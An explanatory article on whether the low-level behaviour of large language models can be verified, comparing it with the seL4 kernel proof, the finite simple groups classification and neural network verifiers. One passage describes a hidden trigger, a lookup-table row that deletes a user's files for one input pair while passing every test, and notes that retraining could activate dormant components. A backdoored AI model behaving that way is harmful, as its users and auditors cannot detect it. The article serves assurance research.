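# Verifying the low-level behaviour of learned systems too large for any one person to trace

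## What would it mean to verify the low-level behaviour of a learned system?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Most current ones, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, are artificial neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers don't know how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones and give the network a single task, predicting the next word in a snippet of text. After each of trillions of attempts, a separate algorithm nudges the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely, so nobody decides what any individual parameter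 is for.

Anyone who has a trained network's files can inspect all of it. They can print any parameter and record any activation, which is a number the network computes internally while processing a particular input. The system's low-level behaviour consists entirely of this arithmetic. It is hard to get from the arithmetic to a statement worth relying on, such as "this model will never repeat a password that it comes across in a file". Verifying a system, in the strict sense, means showing that a precise statement of that kind (a specification) holds for every case in a stated range. Whether anyone can do that for a large network depends on how the network computes.

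### How a transformer computes

Almost all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form suited to analysing its parts. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. A last step, the unembedding, turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine how probable each token is to come next.

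The list that accumulates in this way is the residual stream. There is one for each token position, and at any depth it is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. In large models it can be tens of thousands of numbers long. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, where any later layer can use it. The stream itself does no processing. A plain running sum does not exactly describe some recent models. In Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, layers can also draw on earlier layers' streams through a separate scoring step (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026).

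Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads that operate in parallel, and a head works in three steps:

1. It computes a value for every position, v_j = W_V x_j, where x_j is the residual stream at position j and W_V is a table of parameters.
2. It mixes those values, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where A_ij is a fraction that sets how much position i draws on position j.
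3. It converts the mixture with another table, W_O r_i, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

The fractions A_ij come from a separate calculation, which scores pairs of positions using two more tables and rescales the scores to sum to one. In the text "Maria put the kettle on because she", a head processing "she" might give "Maria" a fraction of 0.9, and so copy information about Maria to the position of "she". Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from is separable from what it copies, so a researcher can study the two separately.

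Between the attention layers sit MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron), which treat each position separately and consist of neurons. One neuron's arithmetic fits on a few lines. Suppose the residual stream were only three numbers long and held (2, −1, 3). The neuron has three input weights, (0.5, 2, 1), and a constant, −0.5. It multiplies and adds:

0.5 × 2 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.5

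The neuron then applies a fixed rule. A common one keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero, so here the activation is 1.5. The neuron multiplies the activation by its output weights, say (0.2, 0, −0.4), and adds the result to the stream, which now holds (2.3, −1, 2.4).

The whole neuron has only seven parameters, and a schoolchild could check it. But if the third number in the stream changes from 3 to 1, the sum falls to −0.5, the activation is zero, and the neuron adds nothing. The same weights can therefore have an effect for one input and none for another, which matters a great deal once there are many neurons.

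### Why reading every step is not tracing the behaviour

In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a language model whose weights anyone can download. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to the company's description, reprinted in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. The largest version of the file is 2.22 terabytes. A person looking at one parameter a second would need about 35,000 years to see every parameter. Kimi K3 is bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

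Reading time is arguably a smaller problem than working out how the steps combine, since a computer can read the file quickly. Elhage and colleagues (2021) start with a model whose steps hardly combine, a transformer with no layers. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, and its two parameter tables multiply into a single table of which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack", for instance). Reading that table is enough to know the model's behaviour. A model with one attention layer and no neurons can be written as the sum of that first table and a set of others, which cover patterns where an earlier token A changes the probability that C follows B. Each term in the sum is a path from input to output that a researcher can study separately. Elhage and colleagues went no further than two layers and left out MLP layers, and they reported much less success in understanding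 neurons.

Depth is one reason the method fails. Every layer adds to the same stream, so any layer can use what any earlier layer put there. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers and therefore 4,560 pairs of layers. Each pair has an implied direct connection, which is not stored in the parameter file and has to be computed by multiplying weights together. The neurons' signals also have to overlap in the stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its entries by about a hundred to one. This overlap is one reason a single neuron often has no single meaning.

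Neurons can also switch on and off, and forty of them allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, roughly one for every parameter in Ergo. Nobody has a list of the combinations a trained network reaches, though it may never reach most of them. Ergo and Kimi K3 have further possible combinations because both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks of neurons ("experts") and send each token through only a few. Kimi K3 uses 16 experts out of 896, which can be chosen in about 7 × 10^33 ways in one layer.

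Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for trivial variations of the same task, and that some contain many independent clusters of components that all do the same job. In some experiments on real models, researchers switched off one part and other parts took over its function. So an engineer can correctly trace one path through the network, number by number, and still not know whether the model would have produced the same answer without that path.

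### Verification, testing and audit

People use "verify" for anything from mathematical proof to informal inspection. It is more useful to distinguish these activities by what we can conclude when they find no problems.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the ones the tester wanted. If the system passes on a thousand inputs, the tester knows that it behaves as wanted on those inputs. If they were a random sample from a larger population, the tester can also estimate how often the system fails in that population, though not in a different one. Verification covers every case in the stated range, including those nobody ran. An audit is a search for problems using whatever testing, questioning and internal inspection the auditors have access to. A clean audit means only that those auditors found no problems with the time and tools they had.

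Verification gives the strongest result, but only about a written specification. "The output never contains any string on this list" is precise enough to prove or disprove, but "The model never helps anyone commit fraud" is not yet. An auditor can find a problem that nobody thought to specify, which is a serious advantage for a system as general as a language model.

Testing can amount to verification when the range of inputs is small enough to run in full. For language models, this is true only of toy ranges. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are around 10^52 different inputs of just ten tokens, and the model accepts inputs of up to a million. Covering every case in a larger range requires reasoning about the computation.

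### Claims about behaviour, about mechanism and about absence

Suppose Program A adds two whole numbers digit by digit, with carries. Program B looks up the answer in a table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and outputs 0 for any other pair. A tester tries all 10,000 pairs in the table, and both programs get every one right. But for 100 + 1, Program A outputs 101 and Program B outputs 0.

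An interface is the boundary at which someone specifies and checks what goes into a system and what must come out. "For every pair from 0 to 99, the output is the sum" is a claim about behaviour at an interface, and it is true of both programs. The 10,000 runs verify it because they cover every pair, but they provide no support for the same claim about larger numbers. A tester who extends the claim to larger numbers is assuming, probably without noticing, that the program works by a rule.

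That assumption is a claim about mechanism, the internal process that produces the behaviour. "This program adds by carrying digits" is true of Program A and false of Program B. No test inside the range could tell them apart, but reading the code could. A true account of mechanism also covers untested inputs, so anyone who knows how Program A works can predict its answer to 100 + 1 without running it. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover the mechanisms inside trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal with it. The second criterion is much easier to meet. An engineer might know enough about a model to steer it in a useful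 direction and still be unable to predict what it will do on an input that no one has tried.

Trained networks sometimes produce right answers by unexpected methods. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The network used a method built on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, where a person would add and carry, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect. They also cite image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The addition method computes the right answer, but the finger cue presumably doesn't help when nobody is holding the fish. Someone who saw only correct answers on familiar inputs could not have told whether a network's unexpected method would keep working on unfamiliar ones.

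If Program B had one more row, which deleted the user's files for the pair 7,341 and 286, all 10,000 tests would still pass. The statement "Program B looks up its answers in a table" would also still be true. An inspector who had confirmed it on fifty rows would have a correct account of how the program works but would have missed the row that deletes files. The user wanted to know that the program contains nothing harmful, which is a claim about absence that neither the tests nor the account of the mechanism established.

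Claims that a system has no harmful behaviour are the hardest to support because they cover every input and every part of the system. One example is enough to show that the system does harm on some input, but a claim of absence could be false because of any input or part the inspector skipped. For the same reason, a long run of discoveries is little evidence that the search is nearly over.

Some systems are harder to verify than others. The claim about Program A is easy to check because a reviewer can read its few lines of code and see that none deletes anything. A short rule can be checked once for infinitely many inputs, while a long table has to be checked entry by entry. A trained network seems to be a mixture of the two. The small transformers of Elhage and colleagues are largely tables, while the modular addition network learned something much closer to a rule. No one can currently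 say how much of a trillion-parameter model is table and how much is rule.

Inspecting a learned system's parts is one of the few ways to learn about its behaviour on inputs that no one will ever run. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a component that handles some rare kind of text may do almost nothing throughout a test. An engineer who could verify good behaviour on every possible input would have little need to look inside, as long as the system never changed, because a harmful component that never affects the output does no harm. But nobody can check every input, and systems do sometimes change. Ergo's licence lets users retrain and modify the model, which could activate something that had no effect on the version Amazon tested.

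A proof also needs a more precise specification than "harmful". File deletion is easy to specify, but whether a paragraph of chemistry does harm depends on who asked for it and what they do next, and the weights don't contain that information. In practice, anyone who wants to prove that harmful behaviour is absent has to narrow the claim to a particular harm, a stated set of inputs and one fixed version of the model. Each restriction makes the claim easier to prove but less like the assurance the user wanted. With enough restrictions, it becomes an ordinary claim about behaviour at an interface. Such a claim can be very useful, as long as nobody reports it as proof that the model contains nothing harmful.

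## How are other systems checked when no single person understands them?

Engineers and mathematicians often rely on programs and proofs that no single person has checked in full. They divide the work into parts that one person can check, and argue that if every part is sound, so is the whole. They can make mistakes both in choosing where to divide the work and in the final argument.

### Modules and what they hide

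Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing the same small program among programmers. The program makes an index from lines of text. It produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end ("red brick house", "brick house red", "house red brick"), then lists all the rotations in alphabetical order.

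The first design has one module for each main step: input, rotation, alphabetising and output. These modules work directly on shared tables in memory, so everyone has to know how the tables are laid out. In the second design, one module stores the lines and is the only one that depends on how they are stored. The others call it with requests such as "the third character of the second word of line 5". If the team later packs the characters differently, the first design needs changes in every module and the second in only one. Parnas called this principle information hiding. It also makes the program easier to understand, because a reader of the first design has to learn something about three other modules to understand the output module. Parnas thought this wasn't true of the second design, though he called that a subjective judgment.

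He also pointed out that both designs could produce exactly the same running program. The boundaries belong to the descriptions people use to write, change and understand a program, and the file the computer runs need not contain them. With a trained network, there is little besides the runnable file.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Good boundaries let people check parts separately, but someone still has to combine the results. The usual way is the assume-guarantee rule. For two components A and B, it needs two things:

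1. If B meets its guarantee, then A meets its guarantee.
2. B meets its guarantee, whatever A does.

It follows that both guarantees hold when the components run together.

Suppose a shop's till has two components. B takes the digits the cashier types and outputs the last two. A takes that number and returns a price from a table with rows 0 to 99. A is guaranteed to find a row if the number is between 0 and 99, and B is guaranteed to output a number in that range. One reviewer reads A and confirms that every number from 0 to 99 has a row. Another reads B and confirms that it outputs only two digits, which can't make a number above 99. Neither reviewer has read both components, but together they have shown that the till never looks for a missing row. They haven't shown that it charges the right price, because if the cashier types 1234, the till returns the price for 34.

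The rule fails when the reasoning is circular. Suppose components A and B each output the last number they received from the other, and reviewers want to guarantee that each always outputs zero. They can prove that if B always outputs zero, so does A, and vice versa. But these proofs don't show that either component outputs zero, because if the loop starts with a 7, both output 7 forever.

Loops are common in real systems. To handle them, the reviewers also show that the first number is zero and that each output depends only on earlier ones. It follows that the second number is zero, then the third, and so on.

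### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof for seL4, a small kernel with 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 in assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor).

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed specification of how it does it, and the C code itself. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any task that is ready to run, or else an idle task, and the detailed one fixes an order of priority. The team proved that every step the C code can take matches a step the detailed specification allows, and that every step the detailed specification allows matches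 one the abstract specification allows. Many further properties can then be proved from the abstract specification alone, which is about a third of the size of the C code.

Within each layer, the proof works function by function, much as the assume-guarantee rule suggests. Each function has conditions that must hold before it runs and others that must hold afterwards. But the kernel didn't divide neatly into independent parts. The team had to prove more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must stay true as the kernel runs, such as "this list has no broken links". For an invariant about shared data, they had to show that every kernel operation preserves it, even operations unrelated to that data. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof. Klein writes in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that kernels of this kind typically lack the modularity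 and strong internal abstractions that would make verification scale better.

Klein writes that the formal proof of the seL4 kernel was too large for anyone on the team to keep fully in their head. It runs to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of them spent on general tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. The team trusted the proof because a program called Isabelle checked every step, and because a separate, much smaller program can check it again. Heiser (2009) argued in *seL4 kernel is formally verified* that the proof's size is therefore irrelevant to its trustworthiness. People still have to read the specification and the model of how C behaves, since no checker can determine whether the specification describes what users want.

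Student projects and work on a second version had exposed 16 defects in the code before the C verification began in earnest. Verification exposed another 144, mostly typing errors, misread specifications and changes somebody had forgotten to make. Many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

However, changes can take a lot of work to re-verify. One late feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke invariants elsewhere. The proofs also cover only particular configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification* listed 18 of 32 as verified in 2024.

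The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs, so a reviewer who doubts the result can see which parts to examine. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler correctly translates C into processor instructions, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output. The developers still run tests, which include code that the proofs assume is correct.

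A verified kernel can also reduce how much else needs checking. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to either a secret or a top-secret network and must never pass information between them. It contains copies of Linux, each around a million lines long, which nobody tries to verify. The kernel restricts what each copy can reach, and a manager program of about 2,000 lines wipes the old copy and starts a new one when the user switches networks. Only the kernel and the manager have to be correct for the secrets to stay separate. The team had not yet formally proved that its simplified model matched the detailed design.

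### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians attempted a larger proof without a machine to check it. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which any two combine to give another and each can be undone. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families or to a list of 26 exceptions, and that no others exist.

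Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, describes a proof strategy with four cases: small odd, large odd, small even and large even. Many mathematicians worked on different cases, and the proof was scattered over hundreds of journal articles, some of which cited articles that never appeared. Aschbacher, in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, dated the proof's completion to the summer of 1980, when at least a thousand pages had yet to appear in print.

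Lipton (2018), in *A Dumb Group Theory Question*, recounts that one of the four cases in the proof classifying the finite simple groups, the small even or "quasithin" case, turned out to be incomplete. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages. Aschbacher's review from that year, excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, mentions other gaps, most of which mathematicians had fixed quickly. The theorem still held, but people had been relying on it for more than twenty years before this part of the proof was complete.

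Ordinary refereeing is not designed to catch such a gap. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told the online magazine Plus that referees don't always check every line, and instead try to convince themselves that the methods are strong enough to prove the main result. Even a referee who checked every line of an article would have little reason to check the articles it cited.

Mathematicians had also made arguments that looked correct but ruled out a group that exists. In *The Classification*, Ronan tells of a group theorist who had "proved" that the Rudvalis group, one of the 26 exceptions in the classification of finite simple groups, could not exist, using only an assumption that is true of it. The worry is that someone made the same mistake about another group, one that nobody strongly believed in. If that group were discovered, mathematicians would need to find the step that had wrongly excluded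 it. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell discuss how philosophers expect a proof to be traceable in this way, usually by a single reader. They argue that the standing of the classification is unavoidably social, which seems right because different people knew different parts of the proof.

A gap between two teams' work also appeared when Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon set out to rewrite the proof in one series of books. Each even-type group has a size, given as a whole number. Aschbacher and Smith's quasithin volumes cover groups up to size 2, and the general argument in the new series starts at 4. The planners had expected the quasithin volumes to include some groups of size 3, but Aschbacher and Smith kept to the original limit. Older papers cover size 3 only under a narrower definition of "even". Everyone involved knew about this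 gap, and in 2018 Solomon said that finishing the series by 2023 depended mostly on closing it. The number of people able to make such repairs was also a concern, and *Last Person Standing* (2009) relays an estimate that within twenty years only one non-retired mathematician would understand the proof well enough.

Proof assistants, programs that check each step of a proof, make missing pieces much harder to overlook. In Lean, one such program, an author who skips a step has to write the word "sorry" in its place. Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, includes a formal proof of the Odd Order Theorem, an early part of the classification. Its authors removed the last "sorry" in August 2026. It stood in for a special case of another theorem, which the source textbooks cited but did not prove, and proving that case required building a whole area of theory from scratch. Lean's creator told the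 Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean allows mathematicians to work with people they have never met. They can set out the structure of a project while others fill in the missing proofs, and nobody has to trust a contributor's competence.

### The map of a fly brain

FlyWire divided up the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Unlike seL4 and the cases of the classification, the brain wasn't designed by people. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the map.

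*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, a study that uses the wiring map, describes how software and people built it from electron-microscope images. Artificial neural networks first marked which parts of the images belonged to the same cell, and people then proofread the result. Other networks detected synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and worked out which cells each synapse connected.

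Software of this kind may cut one neuron in two or merge two into one. A proofreader can often correct either mistake from the nearby images without knowing what the neuron does, so the work is easy to share. Because the automatic detector reports some false synapses, researchers commonly ignore any connection with fewer than a minimum number of synapses. This presumably discards some real weak connections too. The study judges the map's accuracy by comparing it with earlier maps made by other methods, which is good evidence but doesn't guarantee that any particular connection is correct.

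FlyWire shows that a large group can map a system that evolved without a plan. But the result is a wiring diagram, which does not show what the connections do, and a language model's files already provide the equivalent diagram for the model.

### When the interface leaves something out

Even a well-designed boundary can fail if its specification omits something that matters. A processor's documentation describes how each instruction changes the values in memory. Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits timing differences that this description leaves out. To save time, processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the values are as documented. But the discarded work may already have moved data into the cache, a small and fast memory, so reading that data again takes less time.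 By measuring these delays, an attacker can work out secrets that their program had no permission to read.

In 2014, researchers described Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips that store data as electric charge in tightly packed rows of cells. Repeatedly reading one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, so a program can change data it isn't allowed to write. Each read is an ordinary, permitted operation, and the documentation did not cover the possibility that reading one row could affect another. Rowhammer is a less clean example than Spectre, because software relies on memory keeping its contents until something writes to it, and here the chip fails to do that.

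Neither attack would disprove the seL4 theorems. The seL4 Foundation states that the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, and a chip whose bits flip breaks the assumption that hardware behaves as modelled. A user could therefore lose secrets on a machine with a correct proof, and checking the parts more carefully against their existing specifications would not have revealed either attack. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) lists two interfaces that urgently need clarifying, one for protection against timing leaks and the other between the kernel and the programs that run on it.

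### What a trained network lacks

seL4's developers could design boundaries before writing the code, write down what each part had to do, and use a small checker that didn't depend on anyone's memory. The classification had precise statements, but for decades it had no such checker and no complete record of who had proved what. FlyWire's proofreaders had no designed boundaries, but neurons have membranes, and everyone could consult the same images.

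A trained network has no boundaries designed around the jobs its parts do. Its layers all work on the same residual stream, much as the modules in Parnas's first design worked on shared tables. Researchers may still find usable boundaries after training. The parts also have no written specifications, so a reviewer can calculate a layer's output but cannot look up what it should be.

A small trusted checker is easier to supply because every arithmetic operation in the network is known, but people still have to write the precise claim it checks. Developers need no new science to record who checked which component, by what method and on which version of the model. In the 1980s, such a record might have shown mathematicians that nobody had finished the quasithin case of the classification of finite simple groups.

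## Can a machine prove things about a whole network without anyone understanding it?

A machine can do this for some claims. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network meets a specification. Nobody has to know what any neuron is for, because the verifier works only with the network's arithmetic. In 2026 the best verifiers settled thousands of questions about networks with up to millions of parameters. The questions were narrow, though, and the networks were far smaller than a modern language model.

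### The verification problem

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the problem in its usual form. The user supplies a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that describes unsafe outputs. The answer is "no" if some input that meets the first condition produces an unsafe output, and "yes" otherwise. A "no" usually comes with such an input, called a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. A "yes" is much harder to check because it typically covers infinitely many inputs.

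A long-standing test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe the situation in the air. A user might specify that the output must never be "no turn needed" in any situation where another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

Researchers more often study local robustness. They take one picture that the network labels correctly, let each pixel's brightness change slightly, and treat any other label as unsafe.

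### Bounds and splits

Consider a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Both neurons use ReLU, the rule from the earlier example, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(−x)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose the specification forbids any output above 1.5. The simplest way to check this is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn. Since x is at most 1, h1 lies between 0 and 1. h2 also lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound, meaning it is guaranteed to hold, but 2 is above 1.5, so the method can't prove the claim.

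The claim is still true. h1 reaches 1 only when x is 1, and h2 reaches 1 only when x is −1. Interval arithmetic loses this fact because it treats the two neurons as independent. One remedy is to split the problem on the sign of x. If x is zero or more, h2 is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, h1 is zero and y equals −x, also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1 and the network meets the specification.

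Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative must be split into two cases, so n undecided neurons can give 2^n cases. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10^90. Many combinations are impossible in practice (one split settled both neurons above), but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in a time that stays manageable as networks grow.

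*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on the field's annual contest by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a test that illustrates the reason. The test's designer takes a logical formula, such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)", and turns it into a network. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half rules out inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. An allowed input can raise the output to 1 only if it makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be made true, and computer scientists have been looking for a method that can do this since the 1970s.

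But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a logic puzzle. When researchers first checked ACAS Xu, some questions took days and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes each.

### How the leading verifier works

Much of the progress came from better bounds, which put off the need to split. Instead of a lowest and highest number for each neuron, modern verifiers use straight lines, one above the neuron's output and one below it. For x between −1 and 1, the tightest line above h1 is (x + 1)/2, and the tightest line above h2 is (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives:

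y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, so the bound is exactly right without any split.

Straight-line bounds are not always tight enough. Suppose the output is z = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5). As x goes from −1 to 1, z stays at zero, climbs to 0.5 and falls back to zero. The best upper bound that straight lines can give is 0.75, so a verifier that has to prove z never exceeds 0.6 must split the range of x at zero. For x below zero, both neurons output zero, so z is zero. For x above zero, the first neuron's output is exactly x, and the best upper bound falls to 0.5. This completes the proof, even though the second neuron could still be either active or inactive.

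This method, branch and bound, splits only the cases the bounds do not settle. It is the basis of alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois. The team won VNN-COMP in 2024 for the fourth time in a row (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*), and won again in 2025 and 2026.

The "alpha" refers to adjustable slopes. Many lines fit below a neuron's output, and the program tunes their slopes to make the final bound as tight as it can. The "beta" refers to a way of using the result of each split ("this neuron is on") when calculating the bounds. A graphics processor handles many cases at once. In 2025 the developers added a step that discards parts of the input range already proved safe. They report that it cut running time by more than half on one family of control problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025,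 *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

### What verifiers settled in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That share says little about networks in general, since the people who propose the questions choose the difficulty. The separate results that Ladner and colleagues give for each set of questions are more informative:

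| What the network does | What the verifier must show | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on turns (ACAS Xu) | Ten rules about acceptable advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Certifies that a control system is safe | The certificate is valid in every state within set limits | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | Predictions are stable and in the expected range | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
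| Generates a road image and estimates a distance from it | The estimate is close to the distance requested | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Sorts small pictures into 100 categories | The label survives small changes to every pixel | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters seems to matter less than how many inputs can vary, and how far. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but they take only five numbers as input. For the biggest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, some questions allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes across the whole picture. The allowed changes are often tiny. One set of questions tests whether a robot's vision network gives the same answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

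Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one such classifier, which labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the pictures would keep their correct label under any change of up to 2 steps, on a scale of 255, to each colour value. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5%.

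When a proof succeeds, it rules out a specified kind of bad output for every input in a specified range, without explaining how the network works. Because the calculation covers the whole network, it accounts for neurons that almost never activate, which someone inspecting parts one by one could miss.

Users also have to trust the verifier. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 955 from a newcomer whose developer partly blames a last-minute bug, and one from Alpha-beta-CROWN. These are only the errors that the organisers could detect. A false claim of proof goes undetected unless someone finds a counterexample, so the designers of one set of questions hid counterexamples in it. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

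VNN-COMP does not yet require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can recheck, like the one for the seL4 kernel, though its organisers call this a longer-term goal. The case for requiring such proofs grew stronger in 2026, when the runner-up was Vibecheck, a verifier its developers made in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but with recheckable proofs, trust in a verifier's answers would depend much less on who or what wrote it.

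### Two attempts on transformers

Ergo has about 8,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition. The gap is wider for transformers. One set of questions uses two image-processing transformers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and its designers had cut layers and attention heads to make verification feasible.

Transformers are hard to bound for reasons besides size. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so straight lines fit it well, but an attention head multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, both to compute its fractions and to apply them. Most transformers also normalise the residual stream before or after each layer, which means rescaling it using division and square roots. One 2026 paper deals with these obstacles by changing the network, and another by shrinking the set of inputs.

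In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) started with a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The model already used simpler rules, made of straight-line pieces, for its neurons and attention fractions. Somani removed the normalisation steps after training, then replaced the learned scoring in two attention heads with short programs that determine where the heads attend from each token's identity and position. Somani then retrained only those two heads.

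The target was a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that someone claims produces a particular behaviour. Here the behaviour was choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The final circuit has three connections, from the embedding to the first MLP layer, from there to one of the programmed heads, and from that head to the scores for the two marks. Somani proved four things about it for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

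- The circuit picks the right mark for every prompt.
- Changing irrelevant content in a prompt does not change the choice.
- Each of the three connections is necessary for at least one prompt.
- The choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual stream.

The whole check took 67 seconds. Somani points out that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to compare its choices with the right answers. Proof adds most in the fourth result, because that result covers a continuous range that nobody could test in full.

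The result does not extend to the original model, other tokens or prompts outside the list, where Somani reports a counterexample. The model also has other ways to get the answer. With both programmed heads switched off, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

Somani turned to construction because finding an exact circuit in the trained model had gone badly. For a similar task with brackets, one small circuit was right on every prompt used to select it but on only 247 of 256 fresh ones. A second attempt reached 255 of 256. The circuit that finally passed a fresh test used all 144 of the model's attention heads. So Somani's proof still depended on understanding. As with proofs that researchers build from an explanation of a network, someone had to work out a mechanism first, and in this case partly install it.

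In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep the trained models but restrict the inputs. They start with one text, let every number in its embeddings change by up to a small amount, and try to prove that an attention head still gives the most attention to the same token.

Their method gets much tighter bounds by using the fact that a head's fractions sum to one. Suppose the bounds put three fractions at 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. If the verifier treated them separately, the first two could both be 0.5, so it could not prove that the first was larger. But the three lowest values sum to 1, so the fractions must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. As with h1 and h2, the bounds were loose because a connection between quantities was ignored.

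A verifier can separate attention heads that look alike. Earlier researchers had classed two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated tokens. For changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified one head's attention on all 60 test sentences and the other's on only one. The second head's attention may still be stable on the other 59, since a verifier can also fail because its bounds are loose.

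Each set of inputs is too small to contain any other text, because changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token swap. Such a certificate shows that the head's behaviour persists under tiny numerical changes, but not what the head would do if the user changed a word.

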